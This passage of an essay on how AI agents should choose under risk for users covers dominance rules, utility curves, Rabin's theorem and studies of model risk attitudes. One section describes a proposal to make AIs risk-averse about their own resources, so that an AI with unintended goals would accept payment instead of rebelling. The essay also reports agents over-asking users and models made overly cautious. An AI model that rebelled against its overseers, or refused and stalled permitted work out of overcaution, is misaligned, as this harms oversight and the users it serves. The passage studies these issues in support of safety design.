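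Buchak doesn't say exactly where reasonable caution ends, so the developer has to decide. The function p² roughly doubles the weight of a rare loss, so someone who follows it would pay at most about twice the expected loss for a precaution, and would refuse the $1 backup when the expected loss is 40 cents. Many reasonable people would buy it, so p² is probably not cautious enough to be the limit. The function p³ roughly triples the weight, which makes the backup worth buying.

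Buchak's principle is easier for an action to satisfy than dominance. Buchak holds that we may choose an option if no reasonable person would reject it as too *risky*. A dominating action must also satisfy people who are nearly risk-neutral and might reject it as too cautious. Clatterbuck and colleagues focus on the complaint of excessive caution in their reply. They describe a financial planner who is more cautious than the client. The client is less likely to lose savings but also less likely to gain from riskier investments, and future income is the same kind of good as past income. On their view, the client has been deprived of something valuable and has grounds to complain. Anyone who assumes that losses matter more than missed gains is already assuming strong risk aversion.

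In the 2017 paper, Buchak gives a reason for treating the two complaints differently, though Clatterbuck and colleagues write that Buchak gives none. Whoever makes a choice for someone owes that person an explanation if it turns out badly, and a worse result needs a stronger explanation. "It might have been a spasm, and then you would have had relief" is a poor answer to someone in intense pain. Buchak accepts that missed benefits need explaining too, which is why the principle doesn't simply maximise the worst case. So the disagreement is about how much more weight the bad outcomes should get. The idea that worse results need stronger explanations is itself cautious, and someone who doesn't share it has little reason to accept the principle.

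The objection is stronger for some tasks than others. For the plane tickets, too much caution costs the traveller at most $20 per trip, while too much risk could cost $290. But a consultant who flies 50 times a year would lose about $1,000 a year on average by always getting the $420 ticket, and investing retirement savings too cautiously could cost far more over a career. The agent also has many chances to learn what frequent users want, so it has little reason to keep them on the cautious default.

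A developer may also prefer caution out of self-interest. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that courts compensate people more readily for actual losses than for missed gains. A cautious agent can therefore protect its developer from lawsuits while earning its users less money.

### Take the highest average

The last fallback is to ignore risk and buy the $300 ticket, which is roughly what most leading models would do if the developer didn't specify a fallback.

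It is a good rule for small, frequent choices whose risks are independent, such as the consultant's trips. But if the meeting moves, the traveller still has to pay the hotel bill, however well the rule does on average over other trips or other users. The agent should therefore use this rule only when it has good reason to think the user could easily absorb the worst result.

### An order for the fallbacks

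The fallbacks make these choices on the ticket menu:

| Fallback | Choice | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Whichever ticket the traveller picks | $580–600 | $300–580 |
| Hold back | Wait | $450 | $400 |
| Dominate the reference option, then take the highest average | $360 ticket | $590 | $440 |
| Worst case over all risk-averse utilities | $420 ticket | $580 | $580 |
| Risk Principle with r(p) = p² | $420 ticket | $580 | $580 |
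| Highest average | $300 ticket | $600 | $300 |

No single fallback is best for every task. Which one the agent should use depends mainly on how much the user could lose, whether the choice can be undone, and how much trouble it is to ask. A sensible order is:

1. Drop the dominated actions. If the user's instructions and repeated past choices all point to one of the remaining actions, take it.
2. If the user could easily absorb the worst result of any remaining action, take the one with the highest average, or use a relaxed dominance rule with published limits. Don't ask.
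3. Otherwise, if the user can answer in time and the answer could be worth more than the interruption, ask a question that separates the remaining actions.
4. If the user can't answer in time but one of the remaining actions is cheap to undo, take that action and ask afterwards.
5. If none of them is cheap to undo, hold back, provided that the reference option is undominated and waiting won't remove the better options.
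6. If waiting would do harm, follow the Risk Principle, with a degree of caution that the developer has published.

The agent applies the small-stakes rule before it considers asking, because agents already tend to ask too much and users may stop reading constant questions. It should still add up small stakes that share a cause. Twenty $5 purchases from one unreliable seller put $100 at risk, and the user may want to help decide whether to take that risk.

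The worst-case rule over utility functions belongs in the first step, where it is most useful for narrowing the choice. Dominance over the reference option is better used as a check on the last step. If the cautious choice doesn't dominate doing nothing, some risk-averse users would prefer that the agent not act, so an agent that acts anyway should tell the user why.

Suppose the agent has to book tonight while the traveller is asleep, and the possible loss is too large for the small-stakes rule. The $420 ticket is fully refundable, so the agent buys it and leaves a message with the three options. If the traveller prefers the $300 ticket and it is still on sale in the morning, the agent can return the first ticket and buy the cheaper one. The traveller's choice also gives the agent one observation to use on the next trip.

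## How the rule compares with assuming a fixed concave utility

The fallbacks above leave a developer with several rules to write, publish and maintain. The fixed-utility default is simpler. The agent assumes every user has the same concave utility function and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The agent always reaches an answer this way, and it chooses the dominating action when the menu has one. The dominance test adds a check on whether another degree of risk aversion would have led to a different choice.

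### Why the two policies agree when an action dominates

The agreement follows from the weighted sum used earlier to show that capped utilities are enough. If A dominates B, A's capped average minus B's is never negative, and it is positive for at least one payoff, because two actions with the same capped average at every payoff have the same distribution. If the default utility function u is strictly increasing and strictly concave, its slope is always positive and always falling, so every weight in the sum is positive. The sum is therefore positive, and u ranks A above B.

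An agent that maximizes the expected value of a strictly increasing and strictly concave utility function u never takes a dominated action, and it takes the action that dominates all the others if there is one. This is true however badly u describes the user. A dominance rule that uses the fixed utility as its fallback therefore makes the same choice on every menu as the fixed utility alone.

The utility function u must be strictly concave to rule out dominated choices. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between a sure $50 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, so it may pick the gamble if it is listed first, even though the sure $50 dominates. A small amount of concave curvature in u is enough to make the agent choose the sure $50.

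Rounding can cause a similar problem. With CARA utility and an α of 0.01 per dollar, ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds the utility of every payoff above about $3,750 to exactly 1. A program that compares these numbers can't tell $4,000 from $5,000. It should compare certainty equivalents instead, using

CE(X) = −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αX)],

and compute the logarithm in a way that avoids very small intermediate numbers.

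The fixed utility alone doesn't show how much the agent's choice depends on the assumed curve. With a CARA default of α = 0.001, the agent buys the refundable ticket if it costs $390, but buys the $360 ticket with a change fee if the refundable one costs $420. The calculation looks the same in both cases, even though any concave utility function would give the same choice at $390 and the choice at $420 depends on α.

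### What a wrong guess costs

The two policies can differ only where no action dominates. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, gives the example of a choice between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble has the higher mean ($50), but the sure payment has the higher minimum, so neither dominates.

A CARA user is indifferent between the gamble and the $40 when exp(−40α) = ½ + ½ exp(−100α), which gives an α of about 0.0082 per dollar. Less risk-averse users prefer the gamble, and more risk-averse users prefer the $40. The table shows what each kind of user loses, in sure money, if the agent makes the wrong choice for them.

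| User's α | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Loss if the agent takes the $40 | Loss if the agent takes the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | $50.00 | $10.00 | none |
| 0.002 | $47.50 | $7.50 | none |
| 0.005 | $43.81 | $3.81 | none |
| 0.01 | $37.99 | none | $2.01 |
| 0.02 | $28.31 | none | $11.69 |
| 0.05 | $13.73 | none | $26.27 |

An agent that assumes α = 0.01 takes the $40 for everyone. Users with an α of 0.02 or 0.05 also want the $40, so they lose nothing even though the agent's guess is far off. A user with an α of 0.005 loses $3.81. A user loses only when the assumed α and the true one are on opposite sides of 0.0082, so a developer gains little from estimating α precisely unless the estimate is close to a switching point.

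The possible losses are also unequal. Wrongly choosing the sure $40 costs a risk-averse user at most $10, the difference between the gamble's mean and the sure payment, while wrongly choosing the gamble can cost almost $40. If the developer thinks a user has an α of either 0.002 or 0.02, taking the $40 has the lower expected loss once the chance of 0.02 exceeds 39%, so a cautious default can be reasonable even when the lower α is more likely. If the sure payment were only $20, wrongly choosing it could cost up to $30, and wrongly choosing the gamble up to $20.

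### Constant absolute risk aversion, constant relative risk aversion and the logarithm

A developer who assumes a utility function has to choose its shape as well as its steepness. The usual alternative to CARA is constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), u(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where w is wealth and a larger γ means more risk aversion. The logarithm takes the place of this formula when γ = 1. The two families treat the user's existing wealth very differently, as the $40 choice shows:

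| Utility function | Absolute risk aversion at wealth w | The user takes the $40 if |
|---|---|---|
| CARA | α | α is above 0.0082, at any wealth |
| Logarithm (γ = 1) | 1/w | they start with less than $80 |
| CRRA, γ = 2 | 2/w | they start with less than $200 |
| CRRA, γ = 10 | 10/w | they start with less than about $1,170 |

A CRRA user, like most people, becomes more willing to take a given gamble as they get richer, but this means the agent has to know the user's wealth. The logarithmic traveller of the first section preferred the $420 refundable ticket to the $300 one, but that calculation treated the $1,000 travel budget as the traveller's entire wealth. If the same traveller also has $50,000 in accessible savings, they would pay about 30 cents to remove the risk from the $300 ticket, and they prefer that ticket. CRRA with γ of 1 or more also assigns an expected utility of minus infinity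 to any gamble that could leave the user with nothing, so an agent that underestimates the user's wealth may refuse ordinary risks.

CARA avoids both problems, but its coefficient α, like the limits on absolute risk aversion discussed earlier, has to suit the size of the stakes. With α = 0.01, a 50% chance of a million dollars is worth only $69.

For savings, the assumed curve makes almost all of the decision. Suppose a bond fund returns a sure 2%, a share fund gains 30% or loses 14% at even odds, and the savings are the user's whole wealth. Putting more into shares always raises the mean and lowers the worst result, so no split dominates any other. The fixed-utility default still picks one:

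| γ | Best share of savings in the share fund |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 10 | 13% |

Economists use all of these values of γ. On $10,000 of savings, an agent that assumes γ = 5 for a user whose γ is 2 costs that user the equivalent of about $70 a year, and the opposite mistake costs about $160. An agent that reported only "the optimal split is 26%" would hide that the number depends on the developer's assumption.

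### Rabin's calibration theorem

No concave utility function completely handles varying stakes. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that an agent maximizing a concave utility function of wealth will be absurdly risk-averse about large gambles if it is noticeably risk-averse about small ones at every level of wealth.

Suppose someone turns down an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, whatever their wealth. Then the next $11 adds no more utility than the last $10 did. The slope of a concave utility function falls as wealth rises, so the slope $11 above the person's current wealth is at most 10/11 of the slope $10 below it. Each additional $21 of wealth therefore cuts the slope by at least one eleventh. Once the person is $1,000 richer, another dollar adds at most a little over 1% of the utility it would add now.

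The rest of the argument adds up gains and losses, measured in dollars at their current value to the person. The total value of any gain, however large, is at most

21 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 231.

In the other direction, the slope rises by at least a tenth with every $21 lost, so losing $168, or eight such steps, lowers utility by at least 240. That is more than the 231 that any win can add, so the person must refuse an even chance of losing $168 or winning any amount. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, gives a tighter figure of $100. Someone who always refuses to risk $1,000 for an even chance of $1,050 must also refuse to risk $20,000 for an even chance of any sum.

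A similar result holds if the person refuses the small gamble only below a certain level of wealth. If they turn down an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 whenever they have less than $350,000, then at $340,000 they also turn down an even chance of winning $635,670 or losing $4,000.

The theorem means that a default with one fixed utility curve can't handle both taxi fares and pensions the way most people want. If the developer fits the curve to choices about small sums, the agent will refuse excellent investments, and if the developer fits it to investments, the agent will be almost risk-neutral about small sums. For example, a user with logarithmic utility and $50,000 would give up only about 2.5 cents of the $50 average to avoid the $100-or-nothing gamble.

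One reply is that the theorem concerns utility of *wealth*. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, reports an argument by the economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj that expected utility of *income* avoids the problem. An agent could use income by applying its utility function to the payoffs of each choice and ignoring the user's existing wealth. For most utility curves this avoids Rabin's conclusion, but judging each choice in isolation can leave the user with a dominated total, as Rabin and Weizsäcker found. CARA avoids such totals, but switching to income doesn't help CARA avoid Rabin's conclusion, because its choices are the same whether the agent counts wealth or income. A CARA user who takes the $40 over an even chance of $100 must also take a sure $85 over an even chance of any prize, however large.

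Rabin's explanation for caution about small sums is loss aversion. The dominance test works for some loss-averse users. If a user judges each choice by its gains and losses, and a dollar lost counts twice as much as a dollar gained, their utility function is two straight lines with a bend at zero. That function is concave, so the user accepts every dominating action. This guarantee fails if the user's utility is also convex over losses, as in prospect theory. When the guarantee holds, the developer doesn't need to know where the bend is or how sharp it is, as they would if they were choosing a fixed utility function to serve the same user.

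### Risk aversion over an AI's own resources

AI developers may soon have a different reason to build a concave utility function into an agent. Forethought proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources *they* control, such as money and computing power, as a safeguard in case their goals differ from what their developers intended. An AI with unintended goals might consider rebelling for some chance of an enormous gain. Only an enormous payment could persuade a risk-neutral AI not to take that chance, but a small and likely payment would be enough for a sufficiently risk-averse one.

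The proposal recommends CARA and uses α = 0.01 as its running example. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that a rebellion would succeed and a 51% chance that people would honour a promise to pay it for cooperating. A payment of $394 would then make it cooperate, however much a successful rebellion would bring. With an α of 0.000001, the payment has to be about $3.94 million. The method depends on the AI thinking payment more likely than a successful rebellion, so it gives little protection against an AI that is nearly certain to succeed.

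Some properties that make CARA unsuitable for users are advantages here. The function has an upper limit, so no prize is large enough to outweigh a modest payment with better odds. The AI also doesn't become bolder as it gets richer, and trainers can tell whether a choice matches the target without knowing how much wealth the AI thinks it has. But Forethought calls CARA "a bad model of human preferences", and an agent that applied α = 0.01 to a user's money would sell an even chance of a million dollars for $70. Developers therefore shouldn't copy that value from this proposal into a default for users' money.

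The AI's attitude to risk with its own resources also need not determine how it treats the user's. Forethought suggests using payment to control how much risk the AI takks for the user, as hedge funds do when they design bonuses so that cautious traders take more risk with the fund's money. If an AI with CARA utility and α = 0.01 receives a fixed share s of the user's payoff x, its utility from that payoff is 1 − exp(−0.01sx), so it acts on the user's money with an α of 0.01s. With a 2% commission, the effective α is 0.0002, and the AI takes the $100-or-nothing gamble for the user, although it would take the $40 for itself at the same odds. A developer who wants a different curve for the user can make the commission vary with x. This works only if the payment is what motivates the AI, which developers can't assume with current models.

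Researchers have begun to test whether they can train this kind of risk aversion. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, introduced the RiskAverseOOD benchmark, which trains a model on low-stakes gambles and tests it on astronomically large ones. Before training, the small open model Qwen3-8B chose the safe "Cooperate" option in about 2% of the astronomical-stakes cases. The results after training depended on the method:

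| Method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | about 2% |
| Fine-tuning on worked risk-averse answers | about 70% |
| The same, with some questions whose best options tie exactly | about 70% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO) | 52% |
| Adding a "risk-averse" direction to the model's internal activity | 39% |

The attitude carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in other models. But even the best methods failed in about 30% of cases, which is far too often for a safeguard that has to work the first time.

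In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described the risk attitude instead of demonstrating it. They wrote a short "constitution" of first-person statements, including the CARA formula with α = 0.01, and trained each model to behave as if that text were always in its prompt. The training avoided the benchmark's format, which is menus with explicit probabilities. They then tested the models on questions in other formats, such as ones that required the model to act through a software tool. On these questions, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained on the benchmark's own format. On two Gemma models, however, the older methods did as well or better, and one character-trained Gemma model was too cautious on every question close to the indifference point.

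Second-order stochastic dominance can't rank the options in a typical question from this benchmark. The model has $70,000 and chooses between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. Either gamble loses the whole $70,000 if it fails. The second option has a far higher mean, but the first is less likely to end in ruin, so neither dominates. Most people would probably take the second. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 takes the first, because at these stakes its choice depends almost entirely on the chance of ruin.

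Training can also affect choices it wasn't meant to affect. In the Gemma models, risk aversion about the model's own money carried over strongly to hours of computing time and more weakly to lives saved and to a user's money. A developer who makes an agent cautious about its own resources should therefore test whether it also becomes more cautious with the user's.

### Which utility function models already act on

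If the developer specifies no utility function, the agent's choices may still follow one. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models from 2024 and 2025 a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined it. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them, and accepting every contract therefore earned nothing on average.

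The models' decisions were consistent with maximising expected utility given their own estimates, and many of the larger models became noticeably risk-averse after some failures. But every model overestimated its chances. Claude Sonnet 3.5 made money mainly by declining more contracts, without getting much better at telling which ones it could complete, so its caution partly made up for its overconfidence. Replacing that caution with a carefully measured user α, without correcting the estimates, could make such an agent's decisions worse. The dominance test doesn't correct the overconfidence, since it uses the same estimates.

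Studies disagree about how risk-averse models are. Mikaelson and colleagues found most leading models of 2026 close to risk-neutral. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse, to a degree that varied between laboratories. The studies used quite different tasks. Mikaelson and colleagues asked for the sure amount that matched a simple gamble, which a model can answer by calculating the average. Buchanan and Foster described investments by their expected return and standard deviation and required a single-token answer (a word or part of one), which left no room for written reasoning. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, also report that reasoning models and conversational models make different risky choices. The same model probably acts on different utility curves depending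 on whether it calculates before answering.

Buchanan and Foster's results also match the division between the two policies. The models almost always rejected an investment with a lower return and more risk than another. When returns are normally distributed, such an investment is second-order dominated. But moving an option within the menu, or adding a clearly inferior third option, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. This rarely changed the choice unless the model was close to indifferent. An agent that relies on the model's own judgement is therefore fairly dependable when one action dominates, and least dependable in close cases where the user's risk tolerance should decide.

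Other studies find that models' risk attitudes are stable in some respects. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models and 100 people on flying a drone, sorting emergency patients and investing money. Five of the six models kept nearly the same order from cautious to bold in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest at flying and the most cautious at the other two. The models also covered a narrower range of attitudes than the people did, so switching between models won't give every user an agent that matches their risk tolerance.

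Six models from early 2026 differed widely in how they played no-limit Texas Hold'em (Rong, Huang et al., 2026, *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*). At tables with copies of themselves, the three most cautious models voluntarily entered about 18–23% of hands, while GPT-5.4 entered about 45%. When all six played each other, GPT-5.4 won 31% of hands and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 8%. Two users could give the same instructions to agents built on different models and get very different results, even if neither had expressed any preference about risk.

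Part of the difference may be a side effect of safety training. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2–8% fall in its risk appetite, and prompts did not remove the added caution. A developer who updates a model for unrelated reasons could therefore change how an agent handles users' money.

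Developers can replace these inherited attitudes with chosen ones. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to preset degrees of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that takes the level of risk aversion as an input, so a developer can change the level for each user without retraining. This would suit an agent that starts from a default and adjusts as it learns about its user. Menus with a dominating action are a good test of any such model, because the correct choice is the same at every risk-averse setting, and a model whose choice changes between those settings has been trained incorrectly.

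### An agent with a predefined utility

Some agents already act on a utility function that their developers wrote down. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, built a controller called SURE-Act for agents that use software tools. At each step it chooses whether the agent should ask the user, search for information, do something reversible or do something irreversible. It scores each option by

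chance of success − λ × interaction cost − η × chance of a critical error,

where a critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorisation. The developer fixes the weights λ and η in advance.

To train the controller, Liu and colleagues saved 1,036 decision points from simulated tasks, tried every permitted type of action at each one, and let the agent finish the task. This gave them 3,115 outcomes, including the results of actions the agent didn't originally choose. The controller raised the overall score of an agent built on the small model Qwen3-4B by up to 0.0575. It worked best when it handed control back to the agent after choosing the same type of action three times in a row.

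The weights λ and η play the same role as α. They express how much the user minds delay and serious mistakes, and users differ on both. The controller could use a simple version of the dominance test. An option with the highest chance of success, the shortest delay and the lowest chance of a critical error is best for every non-negative λ and η. If asking the user has the lowest chance of a critical error but takes longer than acting, the choice depends on the weights, and the controller could record that.

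### Decide with the fixed utility and flag the choices that depend on it

A developer can combine the two policies, using the fixed utility to choose and the dominance test to find out how much the choice depends on the assumed risk aversion. The agent would follow these steps:

1. Compute each action's certainty equivalent under the default utility function, and select the action with the highest.
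2. Test whether the selected action dominates every alternative. If it does, take it.
3. If it doesn't, repeat the first step for a published range of risk attitudes. If the selected action stays best throughout, take it.
4. Otherwise, flag the choice. Find the attitudes at which the best action changes, and the most that any user in the range could lose from the selected action.
5. If that loss is large enough to justify an interruption, ask the user. If not, take the action and record the flag.

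The test in the second step takes little computation because the agent tests only the action it has already selected. The third step prevents pointless flags. Without it, the agent would flag even Leshno and Levy's example of a choice between a sure $1 and a 99% chance of $1 million.

Suppose the default for the plane tickets is CARA with α = 0.001, and the published range runs from 0 to 0.005, which covers anyone who would pay up to about $24 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $100. With the refundable fare at $390, the agent selects the refundable ticket, finds that it dominates, and buys it. With the fare at $420, the agent selects the $360 ticket and flags it. The $300 ticket would be better for users with an α below about 0.0008, and the $420 ticket for those above about 0.0025. The agent then compares the most that a user in the range could lose:

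| Ticket | Largest loss for a user in the range | Who loses it |
|---|---|---|
| $300, no refund | $71 | The most cautious user |
| $360, $200 change fee | $12 | The most cautious user |
| $420, refundable | $20 | The risk-neutral user |

With the default, the agent has picked the ticket with the smallest possible loss, so it could reasonably buy that ticket without asking. This is partly luck, because with a default of α = 0.0005 the agent would have picked the $300 ticket, and the flag would have shown a possible loss of $71.

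The range also leaves some people out. A traveller who badly needs the $580 tonight could lose up to $140 on the $360 ticket, and no calculation within the range would reveal that risk. The developer should therefore keep the separate cap on losses recommended for the relaxed rules. A $50 cap would block the $360 ticket, so the agent would have to ask the traveller or buy the refundable one.

The developer can also use the recorded flags to see where a better estimate of users' risk aversion would change the choice, and how much money is at stake. On menus where the selected action dominates, a better estimate would change nothing. If nearly all the flags come from savings decisions, the developer should measure users' attitudes to investment risk and can keep the default for plane tickets.
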